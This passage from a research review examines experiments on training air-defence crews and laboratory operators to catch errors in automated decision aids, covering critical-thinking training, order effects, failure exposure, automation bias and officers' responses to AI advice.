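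Even at Newport, it is hard to tell what the training improved. In the scenario where it helped, a contact might have been joining a search and rescue, or using the rescue as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more inclined to call such contacts hostile, while trained officers and the expert were more inclined to offer help with the rescue. The training may have made officers better at telling hostile contacts from harmless ones, or only more reluctant to call anything hostile. Either change would bring their answers closer to the expert's when the expert judged a contact harmless. To separate these explanations, each officer would have had to judge many hostile and many harmless tracks.

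Agreement among the officers rose in both tests, and Cohen and colleagues treat this as another sign of accuracy. But most of the Vincennes's air defence team agreed too, and they were wrong. Officers who have just attended the same class may agree because they learned to reason in the same way.

The researchers checked whether training made officers hesitant, and found that the gap in confidence between their first and second choices did not shrink. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, likewise found no loss of confidence when they taught similar skills to Army officers for ground battles. The air defence officers wrote their answers while the simulator was paused, so the tests don't show whether they could go through the steps as an aircraft approached the ship. The Newport officers took their final test on the day of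 the training, and the Monterey sessions lasted two weeks in all. The researchers report no later test of either group.

### The order of evidence

Experiments with Patriot officers help illustrate the risk of explaining away conflicting evidence. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss to show officers the same information about aircraft in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed both how the officers identified an aircraft and whether they engaged it.

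In probability theory, the order in which independent pieces of evidence arrive does not affect the conclusion. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and is then seen in a corridor reserved for friendly flights, which makes it four times as likely to be friendly as hostile. If it then turns towards a defended airfield, and this halves the odds, they become two to one in favour of friendly. The final odds would be the same if the operator learned of the turn first.

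The order in which evidence arrives can affect people's judgements. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, reports that earlier evidence dominates when operators can explain away the latest evidence (primacy), and that the latest evidence dominates when they can't (recency). For example, an operator who has decided that an aircraft is friendly might attribute a later turn to bad weather. If the aircraft then started jamming the radar, the same operator might forget how well it had kept to its corridor. Adelman found these order effects in two-person teams as well as in individuals, so a second operator does not necessarily prevent them.

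Some order effects are justified, because an aircraft that joins a safe corridor has behaved differently from one that leaves it, even if the operator sees the same two facts in both cases. To measure bias, an instructor therefore needs to change when the crew receives the reports without changing what the aircraft does.

These results point to a possible weakness in STEP. In its second step, officers deliberately explain away evidence that doesn't fit, which can also lead people to keep a first impression despite contrary evidence. Only the third step, in which officers count the assumptions they have made, protects them from this. An officer who runs out of time after the second step but before the third may end up more convinced of the original story than when he started. Something similar may explain the false altitude reports on the Vincennes. An instructor could time trainees to check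 that they reach the third step before they have to decide.

A computer's label usually appears early, so the same effect could make operators less likely to correct a wrong label. An operator who sees "missile" first might then dismiss a speed too low for a missile as a radar error. Adelman's results make this plausible, but he varied the order of information about the aircraft and did not compare right and wrong labels.

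### Training crews to coordinate

STEP, as tested at Newport and Monterey, trains individuals, but crews decide together. Entin, Serfaty and their colleagues at the research company Alphatech designed a TADMUS experiment on coordination with sixty officers. They expected good teams to talk less under pressure because each member anticipates what the others need. The training taught officers to watch for overloaded teammates and help them without being asked. In one version, the tactical action officer also regularly told the team how he saw the situation, so the others had to speak up only when their information differed.

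Green analysed the Monterey part of the experiment, which involved six teams of five officers. Two teams were a comparison group, two had the coordination training, and two had the version with regular situation reports. Each team completed one scenario designed to be stressful and one designed to be calmer, had its training, and then immediately completed another such pair. Observers rated teamwork and performance.

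Green concluded that the training significantly changed the teams' performance. But each group had only two teams, so one unusually good team could have made a large difference. Green was also a participant, and fellow students supplied some of the ratings. The stressful scenarios had no clear effect on performance, perhaps because they weren't stressful enough, so any improvement can't be credited to better resistance to stress.

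Adelman, Christian and colleagues (1998), in *Examining the effects of communication training and team composition*, found that training sometimes improved how Patriot teams communicated but did not make them better at identifying aircraft. The number of hours a team had worked together helped most, but only on the kind of task for which Patriot teams routinely trained. It made no difference on a harder task with conflicting information about unknown aircraft. The researchers compared this harder task to the situation on the Vincennes.

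This limits the case for keeping crews together. Hawley and colleagues argued that Patriot crews need time as a team, and the experiment supports that for routine work. But the researchers did not assign teams their hours of shared experience, and teams that had stayed together may have differed in other ways. Shared experience also teaches operators little about resolving contradictions if contradictions rarely come up.

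Both experiments raise the question of what a crew should communicate. Regular situation reports can spread a mistake as easily as a correct judgement, because teammates may take the leader's account as settled. In a team version of STEP that Cohen and colleagues were testing in Newport in 1998, leaders included in each report the weak points of their judgement, such as missing or conflicting evidence. Other team members played the crystal ball and suggested how the leader could be wrong. A junior operator might find it easier to contradict an officer who has just asked for contrary evidence.

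### Debriefing and stress

Another TADMUS method, guided team self-correction, is used in the debrief. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues helped develop it. The leader asks the crew to examine its own teamwork under set headings, such as whether people passed on information and backed one another up, instead of replaying the exercise minute by minute. Crew members can then recognise the same weakness in several events that looked unrelated.

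Self-correction depends on the crew knowing what went wrong. Crew members who shot at a false track could praise one another for clear reports and a quick shot, unless someone with access to the simulator's record told them the track was false.

Stress-exposure training prepares people for pressure in stages. Trainees usually learn how stress affects them, practise ways of coping with it, and then do the task under increasing pressure from stressors such as noise, time limits or extra work. Johnston and Paris, who worked on TADMUS at a Navy training research centre, wrote that stress-exposure training, team-leader training and critical-thinking training had all improved the performance of individuals and teams.

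They were assessing their own programme, and "performance" can mean several things. Pressure could make a crew member miss an altitude figure that he would normally notice, so training that keeps him calm might help him catch an error. It would help much less if he had never learned that the figure contradicts the label. Staying calm can also help a crew carry out a mistaken engagement efficiently. To find out whether stress-exposure training protects against machine errors, an experimenter would need to put wrong labels into the stressful exercises and count how many the crews accepted.

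### The lens model

Bisantz and colleagues used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to study how people judge simulated air tracks. The model compares the cues an operator uses, such as speed, height and IFF replies, with the cues that actually predict an aircraft's identity. It can therefore show why an operator makes mistakes as well as how often.

The researcher fits two statistical models to the same set of tracks. One predicts each aircraft's true identity from the cues, and the other predicts the operator's judgement from the same cues. An equation then splits the operator's accuracy into parts:

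accuracy = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the operator's judgements and the truth. R<sub>e</sub> is how well the cues predict identity. R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the operator applies a policy. G is how closely that policy matches the best one. C covers any useful knowledge that the two models do not capture, such as a combination of cues.

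In an invented example, the cues predict identity well (R<sub>e</sub> = 0.9) and C is zero. One operator knows which cues matter (G = 0.95) but applies that knowledge unevenly (R<sub>s</sub> = 0.6). Her colleague is very consistent (R<sub>s</sub> = 0.95) but gives too much weight to a missing IFF reply (G = 0.6). Both reach an accuracy of about 0.51. The first operator needs practice, and perhaps a checklist or less to do at once. The second needs an explanation of what a missing reply means, because more practice without correction could entrench the mistake.

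The equation also shows that training has a limit. If R<sub>e</sub> were only 0.5, even an operator who used the cues perfectly could reach no more than 0.5. A better sensor or a report from another unit would then help more than another course.

A researcher could also include the computer's label among the cues. Operators who gave the label more weight than its past accuracy justified would show a form of automation bias. The analysis needs many judgements from each operator, and some of the labels have to be wrong, because if the label and the track's motion always agree, the researcher can't tell which one the operator followed.

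### A trainer for Patriot crews

The Army later developed its own course in judgement. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a set of five computer lessons for new crew members. Trainees see still pictures of a radar display, with information on the mission, the enemy, the terrain, their own equipment and the time available. They choose or rank possible actions and pick the facts that influenced them. The program compares their answers with those agreed by a panel of Patriot experts.

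Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried the lessons, for an average of two hours and 13 minutes. Thirteen were tactical control assistants. None was a commissioned officer, although the lessons were partly intended for new tactical control officers. The soldiers' average scores fell from 76% in the first lesson to between 42% and 53% in the last three. Because the lessons became harder, the scores can't show whether anybody improved.

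The soldiers also rated their own skills on a scale from 0 to 7. Their average rating for countering "erroneous classification of tracks" rose from 3.72 before training to 4.33 afterwards. The rise was about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, and Graves and colleagues did not count it as statistically significant (p = 0.05). They found significant gains in six of eleven skills, mostly those that involved setting priorities and anticipating events.

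The soldiers gave both the "before" and "after" ratings once they had finished the course, so those who liked it may have underrated what they knew beforehand. The trial had no comparison group. Self-ratings are also a poor guide to automation bias, because people seldom notice it in themselves. The trial did show a gap in existing training, since only six of the 20 soldiers said their Patriot training always required them to work out how to counter wrong classifications, and three said it never did.

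Scoring trainees against a panel of experts causes another difficulty. One soldier objected that some of his answers differed from the experts' because his battery followed different procedures. Two others became visibly frustrated when the experts ranked a swarm of Harpy drones as a much greater threat than the two soldiers had. The researchers suggest discussing such disagreements, which seems sensible when a problem has no single right answer. But whether a track is false or an aircraft is friendly is a question of fact. If the experts had all wrongly trusted the computer, the program would have marked down a trainee who correctly questioned it.

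### Unknown tracks and wrong labels

The experiments on critical thinking and coordination gave officers ambiguous tracks to judge. In the tests of STEP, nearly all aircraft appeared as "unknown" and did not answer IFF challenges. In the coordination experiment, every operator saw an ideal, uncluttered air picture. The harder task for the Patriot teams involved conflicting information about unknown aircraft. In the Patriot trainer, soldiers were scored on unidentified aircraft, ballistic missiles, mixed attacks and repairs. Wrong classifications appeared only in the questions about the soldiers' own skills. None of these studies measures automation bias, because none reports how many wrong machine labels people accepted.

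The difference matters because an operator who sees "unknown" knows that the track still has to be identified, while a definite but wrong label gives no such warning. Under STEP, an officer should stop to think only if the situation is unusual or doubtful, and a track labelled "missile" that seems to behave like one may look routine. Officers could therefore become very good at resolving doubtful tracks and still accept a fighter misclassified as a missile, because nothing prompted them to question the label.

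Instructors could adapt the crystal ball exercise by telling a crew that the ball shows the computer's label is wrong. If the track was labelled an anti-radiation missile, the crew would then have to explain what else could produce it, and might think of a friendly aircraft descending towards its base. Operators could not do this for every track, and doing it often might lead them to reject correct labels. They would have to save it for situations where the computer is known to make mistakes or a wrong shot would be particularly harmful.

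In an Army helicopter programme, Cohen and colleagues taught people to monitor the reliability of a computer's advice and to vary how they used it according to their trust in it, the stakes and the time available. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, sets out plans to study training and computer advice together in the last phase of the TADMUS programme. Such a study would provide evidence about automation bias if the computer sometimes gave bad advice and the researchers recorded who followed it.

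In 2006, Hawley and colleagues still listed training for unreliable automation among the unresolved problems of air and missile defence. They pointed out that designers rely on people to override the computer, with the unstated assumption that people can tell when it is wrong. Researchers in process control and aviation have tested that assumption more directly by letting the automation fail while people are learning to use it.

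## Experiments on exposing trainees to automation errors

In failure-exposure training, the automation makes errors that the trainee has to discover. This is meant to make operators check the automation more often and so catch more of its later errors. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether it does in a series of experiments on a simulated spacecraft.

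### The spacecraft simulator

The simulator, called AutoCAMS, imitates a life-support system that automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor fails, and a computer aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can accept the diagnosis at once or first check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. These readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them and disappear after ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each person checked. Operators also had to log a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, which kept them from giving the aid their full attention.

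A diagnosis in AutoCAMS is like the label on a Patriot track, so a wrong diagnosis resembles a misclassification. Opening a reading is like looking up the track's speed or height, and a missed alarm resembles a machine miss. Participants learned to find faults by hand before they worked with the aid, so they had the skill to correct it.

The group published two training experiments in 2008, each with 24 participants. In one, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses. In the other, it failed to warn some trainees of faults. Each experiment also had a comparison group who heard that the aid could fail but saw it work perfectly throughout training.

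### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning. This is good evidence that exposure to errors makes people check more.

The evidence that exposing trainees to automation errors also makes them err less is much weaker. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis during the test, which would be 5 of the 24. Most of those five had tended to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. Five errors are too few for a useful comparison between two groups of 12. Even if four of the five were people who had only heard the warning, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time.

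### Practice with missed alarms

The other experiment produced a clear difference in errors. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students for an hour, in which ten faults occurred. For half of the students, the diagnostic aid did not report two of the ten. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute block an experimenter told them how well they had done, so that nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

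All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% did not notice the tenth fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. These percentages appear to represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, after the researchers excluded one student and lost some data. Even with groups this small, chance alone does not easily explain the difference.

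The trained students also checked readings more often while everything seemed normal. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group.

When the aid missed another fault, the thirteenth, the two groups did about equally well. Only 22% of the students without failure training overlooked it, and 18% of those who had the training. That first group seems to have learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others had learned in training. An air defence crew that learned this way might do so from a missile that had already hit the site it was defending, whereas training would let the crew make that first mistake in a simulator.

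The experiment cannot separate the effect of experiencing the failures from the effect of getting feedback about them. If the system drops a track during an exercise and nobody mentions it afterwards, the crew might learn nothing, because they might never find out.

### Benefits limited to one kind of error

The last of the fourteen faults tested whether practice with missed alarms also helped people resist wrong advice. This time the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students followed its advice. Students who had practised with missed alarms did no better than the others.

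By then, however, all the students had experienced missed alarms, because the aid had missed two faults during the test. On the first nine faults, which provide a fairer comparison, both groups checked about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, so the students who watched more closely between alarms were no more careful once an alarm had sounded. The high error rate on the last fault also suggests that recent experience of missed alarms did little to prevent errors in either group.

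Practice with wrong diagnoses had the opposite effect. Bahner and colleagues report that it had led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly but not to look at more readings when the aid gave no alarm. They had explored this only after seeing the data, so they designed the missed-alarm experiment to test it.

One explanation is that people judge each of the machine's functions separately. Someone who has learned that the alarm is unreliable may still have good reason to trust the diagnoses, which have always been right. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because operators who stopped trusting the whole system after one failure would waste time checking the parts that work.

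Operators also need different habits to catch missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. Catching a missed alarm requires them to keep checking readings when nothing seems wrong. Before accepting a diagnosis, they have to know which readings would contradict it and check those. Practising one habit gives a trainee little practice at the other, so in an air defence exercise, a crew that had learned to dismiss false tracks might still accept a fighter labelled as a missile.

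Distrust sometimes spreads from one function of a system to another, as it did in an earlier experiment cited by Bahner and colleagues. Wiczorek and colleagues found that inaccurate warnings also made students doubt the machine when it gave no warning. But relying on distrust to spread is risky, and instructors can easily avoid that risk by including each kind of error in the training, as Bahner and colleagues recommend.

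### Trust and checking after a failure

Manzey and his colleagues then tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. They divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, then either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The other two groups had the same sequences without the initial error. Only students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand could take part, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey.

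| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the final error, no earlier failure | Followed the final error, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Commission errors were much less frequent after one early failure. This is the best evidence from Berlin that experiencing wrong advice reduces errors as well as increasing checking. The failure occurred during work rather than in a training course, but an instructor could easily stage one in an exercise.

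The researchers also asked the students in the two longer sessions how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, taking about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. Among students who saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then dropped sharply when the aid failed.

Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% among those who had not, and they kept this up even as their trust returned. They did not take significantly longer to check, which matters for crews who have only seconds to decide.

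Manzey and colleagues conclude that an automation failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. However, almost all of the difference in errors came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had not experienced an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, as did two who had. These numbers are too small to show whether the protection from an earlier failure wears off.

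To find out whether exposure has worked, instructors should therefore record what trainees check instead of asking whether they trust the system. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event give the same advice, because people's stated trust in automation is often only weakly related to how much they rely on it. The Patriot soldiers who said their training had made them wary of the machine were describing an attitude, and they may have checked its labels less than they thought.

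### Looking without seeing

Operators can miss an error even after a complete check. In another experiment in the same paper by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 diagnosed every fault by hand. None of the students saw the aid fail during training. When it later gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, while 13 of the 14 working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly.

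Hawley and his colleagues had asked whether Patriot operators should first learn in a less automated setting. These students had learned that way, and over 40% of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manual practice may still have helped, since there was no comparison group that had learned only with the aid. But students who could find a fault unaided did not always do so once the computer had offered an answer.

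Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong, but they spent no longer on each one than when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down as soon as the readings stopped matching the diagnosis.

The experiment with 88 students helped explain this. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis, which was wrong, six had not looked at everything they needed. Of the five who had, only one could report the contradictory evidence correctly, and he could not clearly say why he had ignored it. Three of the others remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, although the flow they had looked at was much too low.

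The students still made the checks but stopped paying attention to what they found, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". The petty officer who misreported the airliner's altitude on the Vincennes may have done the same.

Operators required to look at a track's speed and height before accepting its label could therefore look at both and still miss the error. Critical-thinking training like that given to Navy officers would not help either if the officer had not taken in the evidence he was supposed to explain. Instructors could ask trainees first to say what speed they expect from an object with that label, and then to read the actual speed aloud. The Berlin experiments did not test this, but it would at least make trainees compare the two figures.

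Students were also more likely to leave a check unfinished when it took more effort. They completed 98% of the steps when they could verify a fault from two readings, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch the result. Students with the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they approved it, left out the most steps in these harder cases. For a Patriot crew, the check that takes more effort might be a call to another unit, which is often the only way to get independent evidence.

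### The first failure after reliable service

Operators are particularly vulnerable to the first error of a machine that has always been right. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two forms of first error. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process, some with an aid and some without. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

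Missing advice and wrong advice both made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the advice suddenly stopped, people presumably realised they had to work out the answer themselves, whereas wrong advice looked just like the good advice they had received earlier.

A definite but wrong label differs in the same way from a track marked "unknown", which is a reason to include wrong labels in training as well as the ambiguous tracks that many of the Navy's experiments used. Wickens and colleagues recommend changing the equipment so that aids show when they are less confident. That would mark some wrong labels as doubtful, but it would not help when the computer is confident and wrong.

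A real first failure is also hard to study because each participant can have only one. After that, they know the aid can fail, so they behave differently, as the students in Berlin did at the second missed alarm. Exercises have the same problem. Only the first wrong label shows how a crew would respond to a surprise, because by the fifth they already suspect something. A crew that accepted the first wrong label could therefore still have a reassuring average over all five, even though a real deployment might include only one.

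### Lessons, prompts and a second person

Exposing people to failures takes simulator time, which a lecture or an on-screen reminder could save if it worked as well. The psychologist Linda Skitka tested several such alternatives in research for NASA with Kathleen Mosier, who studied automation bias among pilots. In Skitka's *Automation*, students flew a simplified aircraft simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid signalled when a gauge or a point on the map required them to press a button. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

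In an initial experiment with 80 students, the aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these events, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, of which students followed an average of 3.9. Overall, students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 without it.

These students estimated that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. People who know that a machine makes errors may still not check it. Students who believed that the aid was now responsible for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

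In the next experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs after one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must check them. A third group learned that they must check them and also learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

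| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed (average of 6) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check it, with a lesson on common errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the lesson on common errors clearly reduced commission errors. Ordering students to check had no reliable effect on its own, and neither did the on-screen prompt. The prompt appeared whether the aid was right or wrong, so it could not help students decide which of the aid's instructions to doubt, and they may soon have stopped noticing it.

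None of these measures reduced omission errors. Students who took the lesson were taught to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent, but they still missed as many unannounced events as the others. Perhaps they remembered the lesson when an instruction appeared but had nothing to remind them when the aid was silent. If so, exposure to failures could help most with these errors, because missed alarms in training made the Berlin students check more readings when nothing seemed wrong.

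Skitka counted omission and commission errors but not the correct instructions that students refused to follow, so her results can't show whether the lesson made students better at telling correct instructions from wrong ones (sensitivity) or only changed how readily they rejected instructions (criterion).

A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both had to monitor the instruments, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. Earlier research had suggested that a partner might help, because two people have two chances of noticing an error, or might make things worse, because people often make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching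 a screen for brief flashes.

A companion study with pilots at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. Patriot soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they worried less about misidentified tracks because several people check each one. Skitka's results suggest that this confidence could be misplaced if each person assumes that someone else has looked. Her students shared responsibility for everything, so the results do not show whether a crew would do better if each member had a different check to make.

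### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Taken at face value, that conclusion would leave little point in training crews to catch machine errors.

The experiments are consistent with the review if "prevented" means "eliminated". Two of the 11 students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the next one. Two of the 44 who had already been given a wrong diagnosis followed another. Skitka's students followed 43% of the wrong instructions after their lesson.

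The conclusion is too pessimistic if the word means "reduced". Omission errors at the first missed alarm fell from 80% to 18%, and commission errors in the larger Berlin experiment fell from 20% to 5%. Manzey seems not to have seen a contradiction, since he and his colleagues wrote in 2012 that experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" to automation bias.

The review's claim about instructions is better supported. Everyone in the missed-alarm experiment was told that the aid could fail and that they should check it, yet 80% of those with no other preparation overlooked the first missed alarm. Skitka's order to verify also failed. Her lesson on common errors was also a form of instruction, but it cut commission errors by a third. It may have worked better because it explained how people go wrong, while the order only told them what to do.

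An air force or army commander could reasonably expect fewer wrong shots from a crew that has practised with machine errors, but the training does not eliminate mistakes. It would be a mistake to relax other safeguards, such as requiring explicit consent before a launcher can fire, on the assumption that trained operators will catch every computer error.

### Rare errors

A crew may finish an exercise full of misclassified targets and then see none for months. Research on visual search suggests that the crew may then be more likely to miss one. People who look for weapons in X-ray images or tumours in medical scans miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, who did much of this work, attributed it mainly to a change of criterion, in which observers who seldom find a target come to require more evidence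 before reporting one.

An operator who supervises a computer has to catch wrong labels, which are rare. After seeing thousands of correct labels, she may need very strong evidence before she rejects one. This reluctance is partly reasonable, because the best criterion for rejecting a label depends on how often the computer is wrong. It becomes dangerous when a wrong shot would do exceptional harm.

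Wolfe's group also found a partial remedy in experiments published in 2007. Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable criterion for reporting a target when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. This suggests that brief, repeated exercises with unrealistically many errors could help crews, but the exercises would still need to produce the criterion that suits the real mission.

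Airports do something similar during ordinary work. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags, and inspectors send test items through the checkpoint. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that these measures raise the share of bags that appear to contain a prohibited item to about 2–4%. Screeners therefore regularly see targets that they would otherwise hardly ever encounter.

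### Airport screeners and misplaced warnings

Huegli and colleagues also tested how professional screeners cope with an imperfect detector. They recruited 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 X-ray images, with 15 seconds per image. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything it classed as a possible bomb. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 frames where there was no bomb, so 60% of its warnings were correct.

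The researchers varied where the wrong frames appeared. For one group, all the wrong frames were false alarms on harmless bags. For another, they were all "miscues", where the frame marked something harmless in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. A third group had an equal mixture of the two.

Screeners who met miscues, with or without ordinary false alarms, missed knives about 8 percentage points more often. The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot. The screeners recognised most of the wrong frames as false, but some apparently stopped searching too soon. Similarly, an air defence operator who correctly dismisses a false track might overlook a real missile elsewhere on the display. An exercise that ends as soon as the crew rejects the false track would not reveal that mistake.

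The pattern of errors also mattered. Screeners accepted fewer wrong frames when all of them were miscues than when they were ordinary false alarms or a mixture of the two. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners adapted to the consistent error by looking more closely. Trainees who always meet the same kind of machine error could likewise learn a trick that works only in the exercise.

The results for bombs were more encouraging. Screeners found 90–93% of them, although the detector marked only 75%, so they must have found well over half of the bombs that it missed. All the screeners had certified training in what to look for, and they could see the whole image whether or not the detector had marked the bomb. A Patriot operator has no comparable image to search when the radar fails to create a track.

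Every group practised beforehand on 66 images, with feedback and the same kinds of machine error that they met later, so this experiment did not test failure-exposure training. The miscues still had an effect after the practice, but without an unpractised group, the experiment cannot show whether practice reduced it. Huegli and colleagues recommend changing the procedure instead, so that staff search every bag the detector marks. Air defence crews cannot inspect an aircraft in this way, though they can sometimes ask another unit or a fighter pilot to look at it.

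### From the laboratory to the control station

The experiments on exposure used students who had used the aid for only a few hours. The 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, so experienced crews probably need some protection against it. But an operator who has watched a system work for ten years may not change her habits after one simulated failure, which she could dismiss as the instructor's invention.

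The samples were small, and error rates varied widely between experiments. Among Berlin participants who had not met a wrong diagnosis before, the share who followed the first one ranged from 20% to 74% across experiments, even though all of them used versions of the same simulator. A reduction measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many errors training would prevent elsewhere.

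None of the Berlin experiments tested people weeks or months later. In the one with 88 students, the longest gap between the early failure and the final error was about two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work, habits of relying on automation develop over months and years. The students were also busy, with a fault about every seven minutes in the missed-alarm experiment, whereas a Patriot crew may go an entire watch without a real threat.

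The tasks in these experiments made errors unusually easy to confirm. In Skitka's simulator the gauges were always right, and in the Berlin experiments the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a student who checked carefully would find the error. An air defence operator trained this way may check just as carefully and still miss the error, because her evidence often comes from the same radar that caused the computer's error.

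Mistakes also had only minor consequences for the students. If they ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed on and they could try again. A missile crew cannot undo a hit on a friendly aircraft, and if they spend too long checking, a real missile may get through. Fear of either mistake could make them more careful than the students, or push them towards whichever error their commanders punish less. Manzey and colleagues did not report whether students who had met a failure went on to reject more correct diagnoses, which would have caused a short delay in the simulator but could get people killed in a real attack.

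## Survey experiments on officers and AI advice

Most laboratory experiments on automation errors used students with no military training. Political scientists have since surveyed officers and officer cadets on similar decisions, with advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a human analyst. The researchers test for automation bias and for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. A crew with algorithm aversion would wrongly override the system more often.

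### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn had used to study attitudes to AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Kahn also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis crews.

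Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile, using a guide to the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most of these answers, they read that an AI algorithm or a human analyst had identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

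| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice from AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer after advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (share of easier AI rounds) | 9.0% | 3.9% |

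The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues give overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in their text, but 14% and 23% in their summary tables. The ratio is similar in both, but they do not explain why the two sets of figures differ.

The researchers measured over-reliance using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the guide. The shares in the last row include rounds where the AI was right. For rounds where it was wrong, the researchers estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed its advice, after adjusting for several differences between the groups.

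The cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, while the public hardly did. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The habit is sensible, although the tested advisers in this experiment were no more likely to be right than the untested ones. The cadets had no chance to learn how reliable each adviser was, so they were responding only to a description.

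### How often cadets rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues report almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in both groups, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high, because the researchers counted a response as averse if the AI was right and the participant did not change their answer, which seems to include everyone who had already answered correctly.

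The numbers support this reading. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 44.4% of all rounds would be nearly 90% of the rounds with good advice. But if cadets did about as well as they had during practice, their first answer was already right in roughly three-quarters of those rounds, so the AI agreed with them and they had nothing to change.

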